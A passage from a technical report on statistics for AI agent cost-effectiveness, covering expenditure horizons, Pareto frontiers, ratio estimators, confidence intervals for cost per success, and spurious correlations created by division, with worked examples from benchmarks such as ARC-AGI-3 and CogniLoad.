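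| Expenditure horizon | largest x at which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x) | $100 |

Most benchmarks report the score at a fixed expenditure. Some evaluators instead raise the budget until the score stops improving, which works only if the score eventually levels off. The expenditure needed to reach a fixed score has no finite value if the agent never reaches that score. The taxonomy also includes the expenditure-adjusted score described earlier.

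Another measure of returns to spending is the elasticity, ε, which is the percentage rise in the score when spending rises by 1%. It shows how score per dollar changes as spending grows. Since log(s / x) = log s − log x, where s is the score and x is the spending, the elasticity of the ratio is ε − 1. If ε is 0.5, quadrupling the spending doubles the score and halves the ratio. Score per dollar stays the same across budgets only if ε is 1, meaning that the score is proportional to the spending. If the test has a maximum score, this can hold only up to a certain budget.

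The last three metrics compare the agent with people. In the example, the agent reaches 40% at a tenth of what people cost, 70% at the same cost, and 85% at about three times the cost. The expenditure horizon is $100 because people score higher than the agent at any larger budget. The saving is greatest when the agent spends $25 to reach 61%, a score that would cost people $50.

### When one cost ratio is enough

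As noted earlier, one cost ratio can summarise two models only if one of them is cheaper by the same factor at every score. If model B needs 1/c of what model A does, then

s_B(x) = s_A(c × x), and x_A(s) / x_B(s) = c for every score s.

The reverse is also true for rising curves. If the cost ratio is c at every score, B achieves the same score with x dollars as A does with c × x dollars. METR calls this a horizontal rescaling. On a chart with a logarithmic spending axis, B's curve has the same shape as A's but lies further to the left. If A is the model from the start of this section and B costs a tenth as much at every score, B's curve is 0.55 + 0.15 × log₁₀ x.

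Now take a model C with the curve 0.30 + 0.25 × log₁₀ x. On the same chart, C's line starts lower than A's but climbs more steeply, and the two cross at $10, where both models score 55%. At $1, A leads by 40% to 30%, and at $100, C leads by 80% to 70%. A score of 40% costs $1 with A and $2.51 with C, while a score of 70% costs $100 with A and about $40 with C. Because A is about 2.5 times cheaper at the lower target and C is about 2.5 times cheaper at the higher one, no single number describes their relative cost at both targets.

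Results from real models suggest that a uniform rescaling is often a poor approximation. A uniform rescaling would move a curve sideways on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope, but McFadyen and colleagues found steeper curves for newer models on three benchmarks. The rank correlation between release date and slope was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag challenges and 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench. On the other three benchmarks it was between −0.07 and 0.20. These are rough estimates from six to ten models each. Evaluators who compare costs at a fixed score, as studies of falling prices do, can check whether the rescaling is uniform by repeating the comparison at a low score and a high one.

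### An expenditure horizon for NanoGPT

METR (2026) estimated expenditure horizons for six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to shorten the time that eight Nvidia H100 chips need to train a small language model to a set standard. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

To build a human curve, METR interviewed two leading contributors and asked a language model to estimate the work behind each record. Both methods gave a very rough estimate of 16 hours of work for a 1% speedup, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The agents then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 for each run. Experiments on rented chips made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR did not count computing in the human costs because contributors had spent little on it.

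Training times vary by chance, so METR retested the agents' best results many times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, which gave both a horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300, with Opus 4.8 the highest. By the end of its run, Opus 4.8 had found a speedup of about 1.5%. METR estimates that people would have spent about $3,750 to achieve the same. The contest's maintainer judged changes worth about 60% of this speedup good enough to accept. METR estimates that about $250,000 of human labour has gone into the contest, and concludes that autonomous agents have so far had little effect on its progress.

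An agent that beats people at a budget of $1,000 can't necessarily be run ten times for ten times the gain. METR explains this with a model of apple-picking in which agents can reach only some of the fruit. They pick the low apples cheaply and then find few others, while people keep picking higher up. A second run would start with most of the low apples gone. For the same reason, an agent will have a shorter horizon on a problem that other agents have already worked on.

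The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human cost.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR says the order of the models is roughly preserved, but GPT-5.5 is ahead in the top row and Opus 4.8 in the other two. Raising the assumed cost from $1,000 to $2,500 makes the horizon of Opus 4.8 27 times as long. According to the taxonomy, such instability can occur when the two curves have similar slopes, because a small change in either slope can then move the crossing a long way.

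METR expected the speedup at the crossing to be more stable than the horizon, and this is partly true. For Opus 4.8, dividing each horizon by the assumed cost gives a speedup of 0.12% in the top row, 1.32% in the middle row and 1.44% in the bottom row. The horizon more than quadruples between the middle and bottom rows while the speedup barely changes, but both change more than tenfold between the top and middle rows.

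If agents ever outperform people at every budget, the curves will no longer cross and the horizon will have no finite value, but the human-relative cost at a fixed score would still work.

### Pareto frontiers

Evaluators can avoid choosing a budget, a target or an exchange rate between score and money by publishing the Pareto frontier. A system is on the frontier if every system that scores higher costs more and every cheaper system scores lower. Evaluators can find the frontier by listing the systems from cheapest to most expensive and keeping each one that scores higher than everything cheaper. If four systems cost $1, $3, $5 and $6 per task and solve 50%, 60%, 90% and 85% of tasks, the first three form the frontier. The $6 system drops out because the $5 one costs less and solves more.

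*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argued for judging agents this way and added that a system must also beat random mixes of other systems. A user can divide tasks randomly between two systems and, by changing the split, get any average between the two. Splitting tasks equally between the $1 and $5 systems costs $3 on average and solves 70%, so the $3 system, which solves 60%, drops out as well. The slope of the line between the remaining two is the incremental ratio described earlier, here $10 for each additional success.

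If scores are positive, the system with the highest score per dollar is on the frontier, because any system that scored higher and cost less would have a higher ratio. But the ratio identifies only that system, here the $1 system.

Kapoor and colleagues showed how much measuring cost can change a conclusion. They re-tested three elaborate agents and some simple alternatives on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. One alternative, which they call warming, runs the model again when its code fails the example tests, with a little more randomness each time. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best elaborate agent. Two of the elaborate agents, Reflexion and LDB, cost over 50% more than warming, and the third, LATS, cost over 50 times as much. An accuracy table would have hidden that the extra machinery brought no clear benefit on these problems, though Kapoor and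 colleagues note that it might help on harder ones.

Some leaderboards now publish cost beside score. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000, and plotted frontiers of score against both dollars and tokens. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. Neither model is better on both score and cost, so a reader has to decide whether three more points are worth about five times the price. In most of the study's comparisons, higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy, and a setting that costs more and scores lower can't be on the frontier.

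Noise can affect which systems appear on the frontier. On a test of 100 tasks, a score of 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a system with a three-point lead may be there by luck. Choosing the best result from many makes this worse. If ten systems all have a true success rate of 30%, the highest score will be about 37% on average. In *AI Agents That Matter*, an agent leaves the frontier only if another is significantly better on both measures. This makes it less likely that a good system is dropped because of bad luck, but it also keeps some systems that don't belong there. Evaluators can resample the test runs and report how often each system appears on the frontier.

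A frontier also covers only tested budgets. If an evaluator ran models A and C from the crossing example only at $1, C would cost the same as A and score lower, so it would drop off the frontier even though it would be the better model at $100.

The frontier of a long list of systems can leave readers with too many candidates. If 20 systems had unrelated costs and scores, 3.6 of them would be on the frontier on average. Adding a third unrelated measure, such as response time, would raise this to 7.3. In practice, better systems often cost more, so the frontier is usually longer. If the score always rises with cost, all 20 systems are on it.

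### One model in two scaffolds

Recent results from the ARC Prize Foundation show that the scaffold can affect both the score and the cost. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. The score reflects how efficiently a model uses its moves compared with people. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task, with a line connecting each model's results at different reasoning levels.

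ARC Prize tests models in two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. In the Standard harness, every model gets the same simple interface and must decide which notes to carry forward through a game. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for it. For OpenAI's models, these preserve the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarise long histories. The table shows the score and total run cost for each setting, taken from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the resulting ratio.

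| Reasoning effort | Standard: score and cost | Points per $1,000 | Provider Adapter: score and cost | Points per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 2.4 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 5.7 |
| Xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 1.6 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 5.4 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 1.3 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 5.3 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 0.8 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 5.1 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 0.5 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 4.6 |
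| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 0.7 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 4.1 |

The same model's ratio varies about twelvefold across the table. Only two of the twelve results, the Provider Adapter runs at max and high effort, are on the Pareto frontier. Going from max to high adds 1.3 points for $1,485, and a gain that small could be due to chance. All six Standard results cost more and score lower than every Provider Adapter result.

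More reasoning effort usually came with a lower cost, and in the Standard harness the max setting was both the cheapest and the highest-scoring. This is probably because a model that reasons more works out a game sooner and needs fewer moves. A higher effort setting therefore doesn't necessarily mean higher spending. An evaluator who read these points as a score-cost curve would conclude that spending more makes Astra worse.

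OpenAI had already reported a similar effect with an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when its scaffold kept the model's reasoning and summarised long histories. It also used about a sixth as many output tokens, so its score per output token rose roughly 17-fold. The earlier scaffold had discarded the reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. But summarising doesn't always save money, as the tests of compaction by Sourati and colleagues showed.

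OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings developers use in real products. ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare providers and now publishes both results. A buyer who will use OpenAI's own tools has good reason to prefer the Provider Adapter figures, but comparing them with another model's Standard score mixes the scaffold's effect with the model's. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this problem in a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses.

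## Computing the ratio from task results

An evaluator who has a score and a token count for every task can combine them in more than one way, and the choice can change which of two models scores higher. Suppose model P solves one task in 100 tokens and fails another after 10,000, while model Q solves each task in 1,000 tokens. The last two columns give correct answers per thousand tokens.

| Model | First task | Second task | Mean of per-task ratios | Pooled ratio |
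|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | solved, 100 tokens | failed, 10,000 tokens | (10 + 0) / 2 = 5 | 1 / 10.1 ≈ 0.1 |
| Q | solved, 1,000 tokens | solved, 1,000 tokens | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 | 2 / 2 = 1 |

P is five times as efficient as Q by the mean of per-task ratios, but Q is ten times as efficient as P by the pooled ratio. The pooled ratio applies when all the tasks draw on one budget. For example, with a million tokens and equal numbers of both kinds of task, P would get through 99 of each and give 99 correct answers, while Q would get through 500 of each and give 1,000.

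The mean of per-task ratios fits a user who spends the same number of tokens on each kind of task. With P, half a million tokens is enough for 5,000 attempts at the first kind but only 50 at the second, so P gives 5,000 correct answers and Q gives 1,000. Few users attempt a hundred easy tasks for every hard one without caring whether the hard ones get finished.

The pooled ratio is an average of the per-task ratios, weighted by the tokens each task used. P's failed task used 99% of P's tokens, so it gets 99% of the weight, compared with half in the unweighted mean.

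In *Ratios*, a guide for researchers in psychology and neuroscience, Franz (2007) tested the mean of individual ratios on simulated data and found that it could be consistently too high or too low. In the range where most of his example studies fell, more data made the mean's confidence intervals less reliable because they narrowed around the wrong value. His simulated denominators could be close to zero or negative. Token counts can't be negative, so the problem is milder for them, but very short successes have an effect similar to that of near-zero denominators.

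### The cost of failed runs

A pooled ratio is correct only if its total includes every run. If a successful attempt costs c₁ on average, a failed one costs c₀, and R is the probability of success, then the cost per success is

v = c₁ + c₀ × (1 − R) / R.

The second term is the average cost of the failures that come before a success. An evaluator who counts only the cost of successful runs leaves it out, and the error is largest for the models that fail most.

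In Kaiser and colleagues' results on CogniLoad, leaving out failures would move MiMo-7B-RL from second-to-last place to first in tokens per correct answer. Its correct answers took 2,045 tokens on average, the fewest of the 25 models, while those of OpenAI's o3 took 5,351. But MiMo-7B-RL was right only 6% of the time. With failures included, it used about 33,400 tokens per correct answer, compared with about 6,600 for o3.

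Failed runs can also use more tokens than successful ones. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a study of how agents use software tools, the median failed run took 181,806 input tokens and the median completed run 81,510. The study reports the cost of completed runs separately, because averaging a failed run with a successful one "produces a figure that describes neither". That is a fair objection to the average cost of a run, but not to total cost divided by successes, which is what a buyer who retries will pay. If the two medians were averages and half of all runs failed, each success would take about 263,000 tokens, more than three times the figure for completed runs. The study also reports the completion rate and the cost of failed runs, which a reader needs for this calculation.

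Some failures use few tokens because the model stops early. In *DISCERN*, Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 203 tasks in the life sciences, such as checking genetic data for errors. GPT-4.1 had the highest score per token but the lowest score, 39.8 out of 100. It ran no code on 20 of the 181 tasks in data checking and analysis, which reduced both its token use and its score. Huang and colleagues rightly kept these tasks in both the score and token totals. They advise reading the ratio alongside the score and how much of the work a model carried out.

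### Suites of different sizes

A subtler error in the same benchmark is dividing an average by a total, which makes the ratio depend on the number of tasks. Huang and colleagues divide a model's average score by the tokens it used on the whole suite. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.1 and used 9.86 million tokens, giving 7.92 points per million tokens. If the suite had twice as many tasks of the same kind, Astra's score would stay at 78.1, its tokens would double, and the ratio would fall to 3.96. They warn readers not to compare this ratio between suites of different sizes.

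Using two averages or two totals fixes this. Astra used about 48,600 tokens per task, which gives 1.6 points per thousand tokens, and doubling the number of tasks wouldn't change that figure. The benchmark's other ratio, dollars per point, already uses the cost per task. Correcting the token ratio doesn't change how the models rank within one suite.

Even two averages can weight the tasks differently. The *DISCERN* score weights its three levels equally, so the 22 hypothesis-forming tasks count as much as the 102 analysis tasks. The token total adds up the tokens used on every task. A model that saves tokens on the analysis tasks will therefore improve its ratio more than their share of the score would suggest.

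The number of attempts per task also matters when a ratio counts only tasks solved every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, then divided each model's total cost by its number of successful attempts and, separately, by the number of tasks it solved in all 20. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first on cost per successful attempt, at $0.127, but third on cost per task solved every time, while GPT-6 Astra rose from eighth to second. Both ratios use the same total cost, so the rankings differ only because the definition of success does. With 40 attempts per task, spending would roughly double and the number of tasks solved every time would probably fall, so the second ratio can't be compared with one based on a different number of attempts.

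### Bias and the delta method

A ratio computed from a sample of tasks differs from the one that an unlimited supply of similar tasks would give. Suppose an evaluator runs n tasks and gets an average score s̄ and an average cost c̄, so that r = s̄ / c̄. Let V_s and V_c be the variances of score and cost across tasks, and V_sc their covariance, which is positive if higher-scoring tasks tend to cost more. Then

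bias of r ≈ (r × V_c − V_sc) / (n × c̄²),

variance of r ≈ (V_s − 2r × V_sc + r² × V_c) / (n × c̄²).

The second formula is the delta method, which approximates the ratio with a linear function near the measured averages. *Delta Vectors Unify the Computation for Linear Model Treatment Effects* (2024) gives general versions of both formulas.

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks once each and solves half of them. Attempts cost $2 on average, with a standard deviation of $2; successes average $1.20 and failures $2.80. The ratio is 0.25 successes per dollar, V_s is 0.25, V_c is 4 and V_sc is −0.4. The standard error, the square root of the variance, is 0.042, and the 95% interval is 0.25 ± 0.082, or 0.17 to 0.33.

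Leaving out the covariance would reduce the standard error to 0.035. When failures cost more than successes, a sample with unusually many successes also tends to have an unusually low average cost, and both raise the ratio. If successes cost $2.80 and failures $1.20, the errors would partly cancel and the standard error would be 0.027. Treating the average cost as exact, as people do when they divide the score's interval by it, gives 0.025. Franz found that this shortcut often makes a ratio look more certain than it is.

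The bias in the example is 0.0035, or 1.4% of the ratio, which is small compared with the standard error of 17%. Bias shrinks as 1/n and the standard error as 1/√n, so bias matters mainly in very small samples. An evaluator can correct for it by subtracting the estimated bias from r. *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* (Deng, Knoblich and Lu, 2018), a guide based on online experiments at Microsoft, contains an algorithm that adds the estimate instead, which roughly doubles the bias.

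In simulations by Deng and colleagues, 95% delta-method intervals contained the true ratio 93% to 94% of the time with 20 observations per group, and about 95% of the time with 200. But the average denominator in these simulations was never close to zero. Franz recommends the delta method only if the standard error of the average denominator is less than a third of that average. Cost usually meets this condition, but a success rate, which is the denominator in cost per success, may not. When successes are rare, the relative standard error of the success rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of successes, so meeting Franz's condition takes about ten successes.

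### Fieller's interval

Fieller's method, which dates from the 1940s in its best-known form, works whether or not the denominator is close to zero. It tests every possible value of the ratio and keeps those that the data don't rule out. If the true ratio is ρ, the quantity s̄ − ρ × c̄ should differ from zero only by chance. The interval therefore contains every ρ for which

|s̄ − ρ × c̄| ≤ t × √((V_s − 2ρ × V_sc + ρ² × V_c) / n),

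where t is about 2 for 95% confidence. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation for the limits.

For the 100 tasks above, Fieller's limits are 0.18 and 0.35. This interval extends further above 0.25 than below it, whereas the delta method's interval is always symmetric. The reciprocals of Fieller's limits are also the correct limits for cost per success, $2.86 to $5.60. The delta method is inconsistent here, because its limits for cost per success are not the reciprocals of its limits for successes per dollar.

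von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, explain the method with a drawing. Put the average denominator on the horizontal axis and the average numerator on the vertical one. The ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the measured point. Draw an ellipse around that point to represent its uncertainty, and then the two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse. Their slopes are the limits of the interval.

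If the ellipse crosses the vertical axis, the denominator could be zero and the slope could be arbitrarily steep, so the interval has no finite upper limit. If the ellipse contains the origin, every ratio is consistent with the data. Franz gives an example from a published study in which the denominator was barely distinguishable from zero. Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, while every other method Franz applied gave one below 10.

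Franz cites proofs that any method that always gives finite limits can be wrong far more often than its stated confidence level implies, so an unbounded interval doesn't mean the method has failed.

### Resampling the tasks

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. An evaluator with 100 tasks draws 100 of them at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the pooled ratio. The evaluator repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the ratios as the interval. Each draw must keep a task's score and cost together, because drawing them separately would remove the covariance between them. In the example above, that would shrink the standard error from 0.042 to about 0.035.

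*Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) tested whether shorter written instructions make agents cheaper. It drew 10,000 samples from 40 tasks. Each agent had run each task three times, but the study treated the task rather than the run as the unit. It also compared conditions task by task, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancelled out.

If runs of the same task tend to have similar results, treating all 120 runs as independent would have been a mistake. According to a standard formula that Deng and colleagues quote for groups of equal size, the variance of an average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent runs, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.5, three runs on each of 40 tasks give an average only as precise as 60 independent runs would. Adding new tasks therefore reduces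 the variance more than running the same tasks again.

Sampling error can be small on a large benchmark. Kaiser and colleagues simulated cutting CogniLoad from about 14,000 problems per model to 1,400. The pooled ratio typically changed by 2%, and by more than 7% in only one case in twenty.

### One success in 60 runs

All of these methods work poorly when successes are rare. Suppose an evaluator gets one success in 60 runs at $3.81 each, the price per run on the cheaper of Irregular's two challenges. The total is $228.60, so the estimate is about $229 per success. The table shows 95% intervals, assuming a fixed cost per run.

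| Method | Interval for the cost per success |
|---|---|
| Delta method | −$219 to $677 |
| Fieller | $76 upwards, with no upper limit |
| Bootstrap, keeping every sample | $76 upwards, with no upper limit |
| Bootstrap, discarding samples without a success | $57 to $229 |
| Exact binomial | $43 to about $9,000 |

The delta method gives an interval that includes negative costs, which are impossible. Fieller's set also includes some negative values, which the table omits. About 36% of bootstrap samples leave out the single success, so their cost is infinite. Software that drops these samples without warning gives a finite interval whose upper limit is the estimate.

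The exact method is the best choice here because it uses the actual probabilities of 0, 1, 2 or more successes instead of a normal curve. One success in 60 runs is plausible if the true success rate is anywhere between 0.042% and 8.9%. Dividing the $3.81 cost per run by these rates gives limits of about $9,000 and $43 per success. The estimate of $229 doesn't show that an attacker with $1,000 might be able to afford many successes or might have little chance of even one.

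More runs narrow the interval slowly. Ten successes in 600 runs would cost $2,286 and give the same estimate, with an interval of about $125 to $475. An evaluator can instead decide in advance to stop at the tenth success. Dividing the total spending by ten gives an unbiased estimate of the cost per success, but the evaluator can't know beforehand how much the test will cost.

### When no run succeeds

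If all 60 attempts fail, the cost per success has no finite estimate, but the evaluator can still report a lower bound. If the true success rate is R, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − R)⁶⁰, which falls below 5% once R exceeds 4.9%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most 4.9% and that, at $3.81 per attempt, the cost per success is at least $3.81 / 0.049, or about $78.

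A good shortcut is to divide the total spending by three, which here gives $76. To show with the same confidence that a success costs more than $1,000, an evaluator has to spend about $3,000 without a success. If evaluators follow Irregular's advice and state how much they spent on an unsolved challenge, readers can work out the bound themselves. There is no upper bound, because the model may be unable to do the task at all.

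Leaving tasks with no successes out of a table distorts the figures that remain. Suppose the true success rate on each of many tasks is 1%, so a success costs $381 on average. Sixty runs on a task cost $228.60, so the measured cost per success will be $229 for a task with one success and $114 for a task with two. About 55% of the tasks will have no successes. If the evaluator leaves those cells blank, every published figure will be too low. Printing "at least $78" in them shows readers that expensive cases are missing, though the other figures remain too low.

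Pooling the tasks, by dividing total spending by total successes, gives a finite ratio as long as the model solves at least one task. Averaging the cost per success across tasks gives an infinite result if the model fails every attempt at even one task, which is why Erol and colleagues needed a human expert as a fallback.

The lower bound assumes that the runs are independent and have the same chance of success. It also applies only to the tested operating point. A model that failed sixty times with a limit of 100 steps might succeed with 300, and an attacker with a better scaffold might succeed for much less than $78.

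## Testing whether the ratio says more than its parts

When models differ far more in cost than in score, ranking them by score per dollar gives almost the same list as ranking them from cheapest to most expensive. An evaluator can check for this using only the scores and costs. To check whether the ratio predicts anything useful, the evaluator also needs a separate measure of outcomes, such as how much work customers get done with each model.

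### How much each part varies

Logarithms turn division into subtraction, log(N / D) = log N − log D, so the variance of a log ratio across models has three terms:

Var(log N/D) = Var(log N) + Var(log D) − 2 Cov(log N, log D).

The variances measure proportional differences, so it doesn't matter whether costs are in dollars or cents. If higher-scoring models tend to cost more, the covariance is positive and the ratio varies less. If one variance is much larger than the other, the ratio gives mostly the same information as that part alone.

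Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, published five pairs of scores and costs in September 2026, when it introduced version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index. The index is a weighted average of results on agentic work, coding, general tasks and science.

| Model | Index score | Cost per task | Points per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38 | $0.18 | 211 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42 | $0.25 | 168 |
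| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | $1.40 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $3.26 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | $7.63 | 7 |

The ratio ranks the models in exact order of cost, from cheapest to most expensive. The highest score is only 1.4 times the lowest, while the highest cost is 42 times the lowest. A more expensive model can rank above a cheaper one only if its score is higher by a larger factor than its cost, and that doesn't happen for any pair here.

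The next table applies the identity to these models and to two other datasets. One, *AI Intelligence and Benchmarking Cost*, is a table of seven models posted online in February 2026. It is weaker evidence because its author compiled it with chatbots and estimated some of the costs. The other, in the last row, is Kaiser and colleagues' accuracy and token counts for 25 models on CogniLoad.

| Data | Var(log N) | Var(log D) | 2 Cov | Var(log N/D) |
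|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, five models | 0.023 | 2.615 | 0.443 | 2.195 |
| February table, seven models | 0.011 | 2.075 | 0.185 | 1.901 |
| CogniLoad, 25 models | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 0.366 |

In the September data, the variance of log cost is about 114 times that of log score. In *AI Intelligence and Benchmarking Cost (Feb 2026)* (2026), it is about 180 times, and ranking the models by score per dollar again gives exactly the same order as ranking them from cheapest to most expensive.

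Artificial Analysis picked its examples to show that similar scores can come at very different costs, so they probably exaggerate how much more cost varies than score. But the result holds when a sixth model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is added. Sol scores 47, and Artificial Analysis (2026) puts Astra's cost about 60% above Sol's, which implies roughly $2.04 per task for Sol. With Sol included, the variance of log cost is about 116 times that of log score, and ranking the models by the ratio still orders them from cheapest to most expensive. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports a similar pattern on an index of strategy and operations work, where Claude Fable 5 cost over 100 times as much per task as DeepSeek V4 Pro and scored 12 points higher.

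On CogniLoad, accuracy and tokens vary by similar amounts, so the ratio isn't simply a copy of either one. Nearly half of the variance in log accuracy comes from MiMo-7B-RL, which solved only 6% of the problems. Without that model, the variances are even closer, at 0.19 for accuracy and 0.20 for tokens.

Scores can matter even when they vary little. The difference between 38 and 53 may decide whether a model can do a customer's work at all, but it has the same effect on score per dollar as a 28% price cut. The choice of zero also matters, as it did for the multiple-choice tests. GLM-5.3-Flash overtakes Luna if the evaluator sets the index's zero above 27.7 points.

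All the figures in such a calculation should come from one version of an index. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* now uses version 5.0.1, which has a different set of tests. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model at 57 points and $6.24 per task. That works out to 9 points per dollar instead of 16, probably because the tests changed.

### Predicting an outside outcome

Even if both parts vary, dividing one by the other may be the wrong way to combine them. To find out, an evaluator needs an outcome Y that nobody calculated from N or D, such as the number of support tickets that customers resolve each month with each model. The evaluator then fits

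log Y = a + b × log N + c × log D.

The same equation can be written as

log Y = a + b × log(N/D) + (b + c) × log D.

In this kind of regression, the ratio is a sufficient summary only if b + c is zero, meaning the two coefficients are equal and opposite. The cost then adds nothing once the ratio is known.

Suppose the fit gives b = 1.2 and c = −0.2. Take the two systems from the beginning of this report, one that solves 20% of tasks at $1 and one that solves 80% at $4. They have the same ratio, but the regression predicts that customers will resolve 4^1.2 × 4^−0.2 = 4 times as many tickets with the second. With b = 1 and c = −1, it would predict the same number for both.

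The evaluator should also check the predictions on models that weren't used in the fit. This means fitting four regressions (score alone, cost alone, the ratio alone, and score and cost together), leaving out some models each time and measuring the error on those. Leaving out all of one developer's models together is safer, because they tend to resemble each other, and keeping some in the fit would make the predictions for the rest look too good.

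If the ratio predicts better than either part alone but worse than both together, it is useful but loses information. If it predicts as well as both together, readers interested in this outcome can probably rely on it. It may even predict better than both together, because it needs one fewer coefficient. With 14 models, estimating an extra coefficient adds about a fourteenth of the noise variance, or 7%, to the expected squared error. A ratio that is only roughly right can beat the more flexible regression if forcing the coefficients to be equal and opposite adds less error than that. This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because the two parts still contain all the information, but there are too few models to estimate their separate effects well.

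Psychologists use the term incremental validity for how much a new test improves a prediction that already uses existing measures. A ratio N/D can be checked in a similar way. Adding log(N/D) to a linear regression on log N and log D cannot improve the fit, because log(N/D) equals log N minus log D. Adding N/D to a regression on N and D can improve the fit, but this may only mean that the relationship is curved. The evaluator should try logarithms before concluding that the ratio contributes something of its own.

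A handful of models is too few for these tests. Among the five from Artificial Analysis, log score and log cost have a correlation of 0.91, which makes the standard errors of b and c about 2.4 times as large as if the two were uncorrelated. With these data, it would be hard to tell coefficients of 1 and −1 from 1.2 and −0.2.

### Shuffling the pairs

A ratio depends on which score goes with which cost. An evaluator can measure how much this pairing contributes by randomly reassigning the costs among the models, recalculating the ratios, and repeating this many times.

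The five scores can be assigned to the five models in only 120 ways, so the evaluator can check them all. In 108 of them, score per dollar ranks the models from cheapest to most expensive. In the other 12, the only change is that the two cheapest models swap places, with 212 and 211 points per dollar. The ranking in the first table would therefore have been almost the same no matter which model earned which score.

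The pairing of scores with costs isn't random, though. In the actual data, higher-scoring models always cost more than lower-scoring ones, which is true of only 4 of the 120 arrangements. Shuffling raises the variance of the log ratio from 2.195 to an average of 2.638, the sum of the two separate variances. On CogniLoad it would rise from 0.366 to 0.611. The pairing can therefore clearly affect the size of the ratios while barely changing their order.

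To test whether pairing each score with its own cost helps prediction, the evaluator shuffles the costs, recomputes the ratios, and checks how well they predict the outside outcome. If the shuffled ratios predict it about as well as the real ones, the ratio's apparent predictive power comes from the scores alone.

Evaluators can also shuffle costs between tasks within a single system. In the earlier example of system A, an easy task cost $1 per attempt and a hard one $9, and a buyer who needed both solved could expect to pay about $91. Swapping the two costs reduces the expected total to $20. With hundreds of tasks, the evaluator can check whether the real figure lies outside the range that shuffling produces. This test doesn't work for a pooled ratio such as Kaiser and colleagues' token efficiency, because shuffling doesn't change the total number of correct answers or tokens.

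### Correlations created by division

Dividing two unrelated quantities by the same third quantity produces ratios that are correlated. The statistician Karl Pearson pointed this out in 1897, in a paper on measurements of bones and organs. He imagined someone assembling skeletons from bones picked at random. Dividing the lengths of the thigh bone and shin bone in each skeleton by the length of its upper arm bone would give two ratios with a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5. A biologist might take this as evidence that the bones in each skeleton came from one individual.

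The size of the effect is easy to derive in logarithms. Suppose x, y and z are unrelated and their logarithms all have variance v. The logarithms of x/z and y/z both contain −log z, so their covariance is v. Each has a variance of v + v = 2v. The correlation is therefore

v / 2v = 0.5.

The correlation is higher if the denominator varies more than the numerators. If two unrelated scores varied as little as the Intelligence Index did in September, and both were divided by the same cost, which varied as much as the costs in that table, the correlation between the two ratios would be 2.615 / (2.615 + 0.023), or 0.99. An almost perfect correlation between coding points per dollar and science points per dollar would therefore be very little evidence that good coding models are also good at science.

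A ratio is also correlated with its own parts. If the numerator N and denominator D are unrelated and their logs have equal variance, log(N/D) has a correlation of 0.71 with log N and −0.71 with log D. Evaluators should therefore use the value that shuffled data would give, not zero, as the baseline for any correlation involving a ratio.

Researchers disagree about how to use ratios in a regression. Kronmal (1993), in *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited*, recommends including a ratio only alongside the variables that make it up. He discusses an invented example from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, in which dividing the numbers of storks and births by the number of women makes storks and births seem linked. One argument for Kronmal's rule is that N/D is the product of N and 1/D, and a regression that includes a product but omits its factors can make one factor's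 effect look like an effect of the product.

Firebaugh and Gibbs (1985), in *User's Guide to Ratio Variables*, defend some ratio regressions as a legitimate way of controlling for size. Suppose a company wants to know whether spending more on AI helps its teams fix more bugs. Let Y be the number of bugs a team fixes, X its spending on AI and Z its number of engineers:

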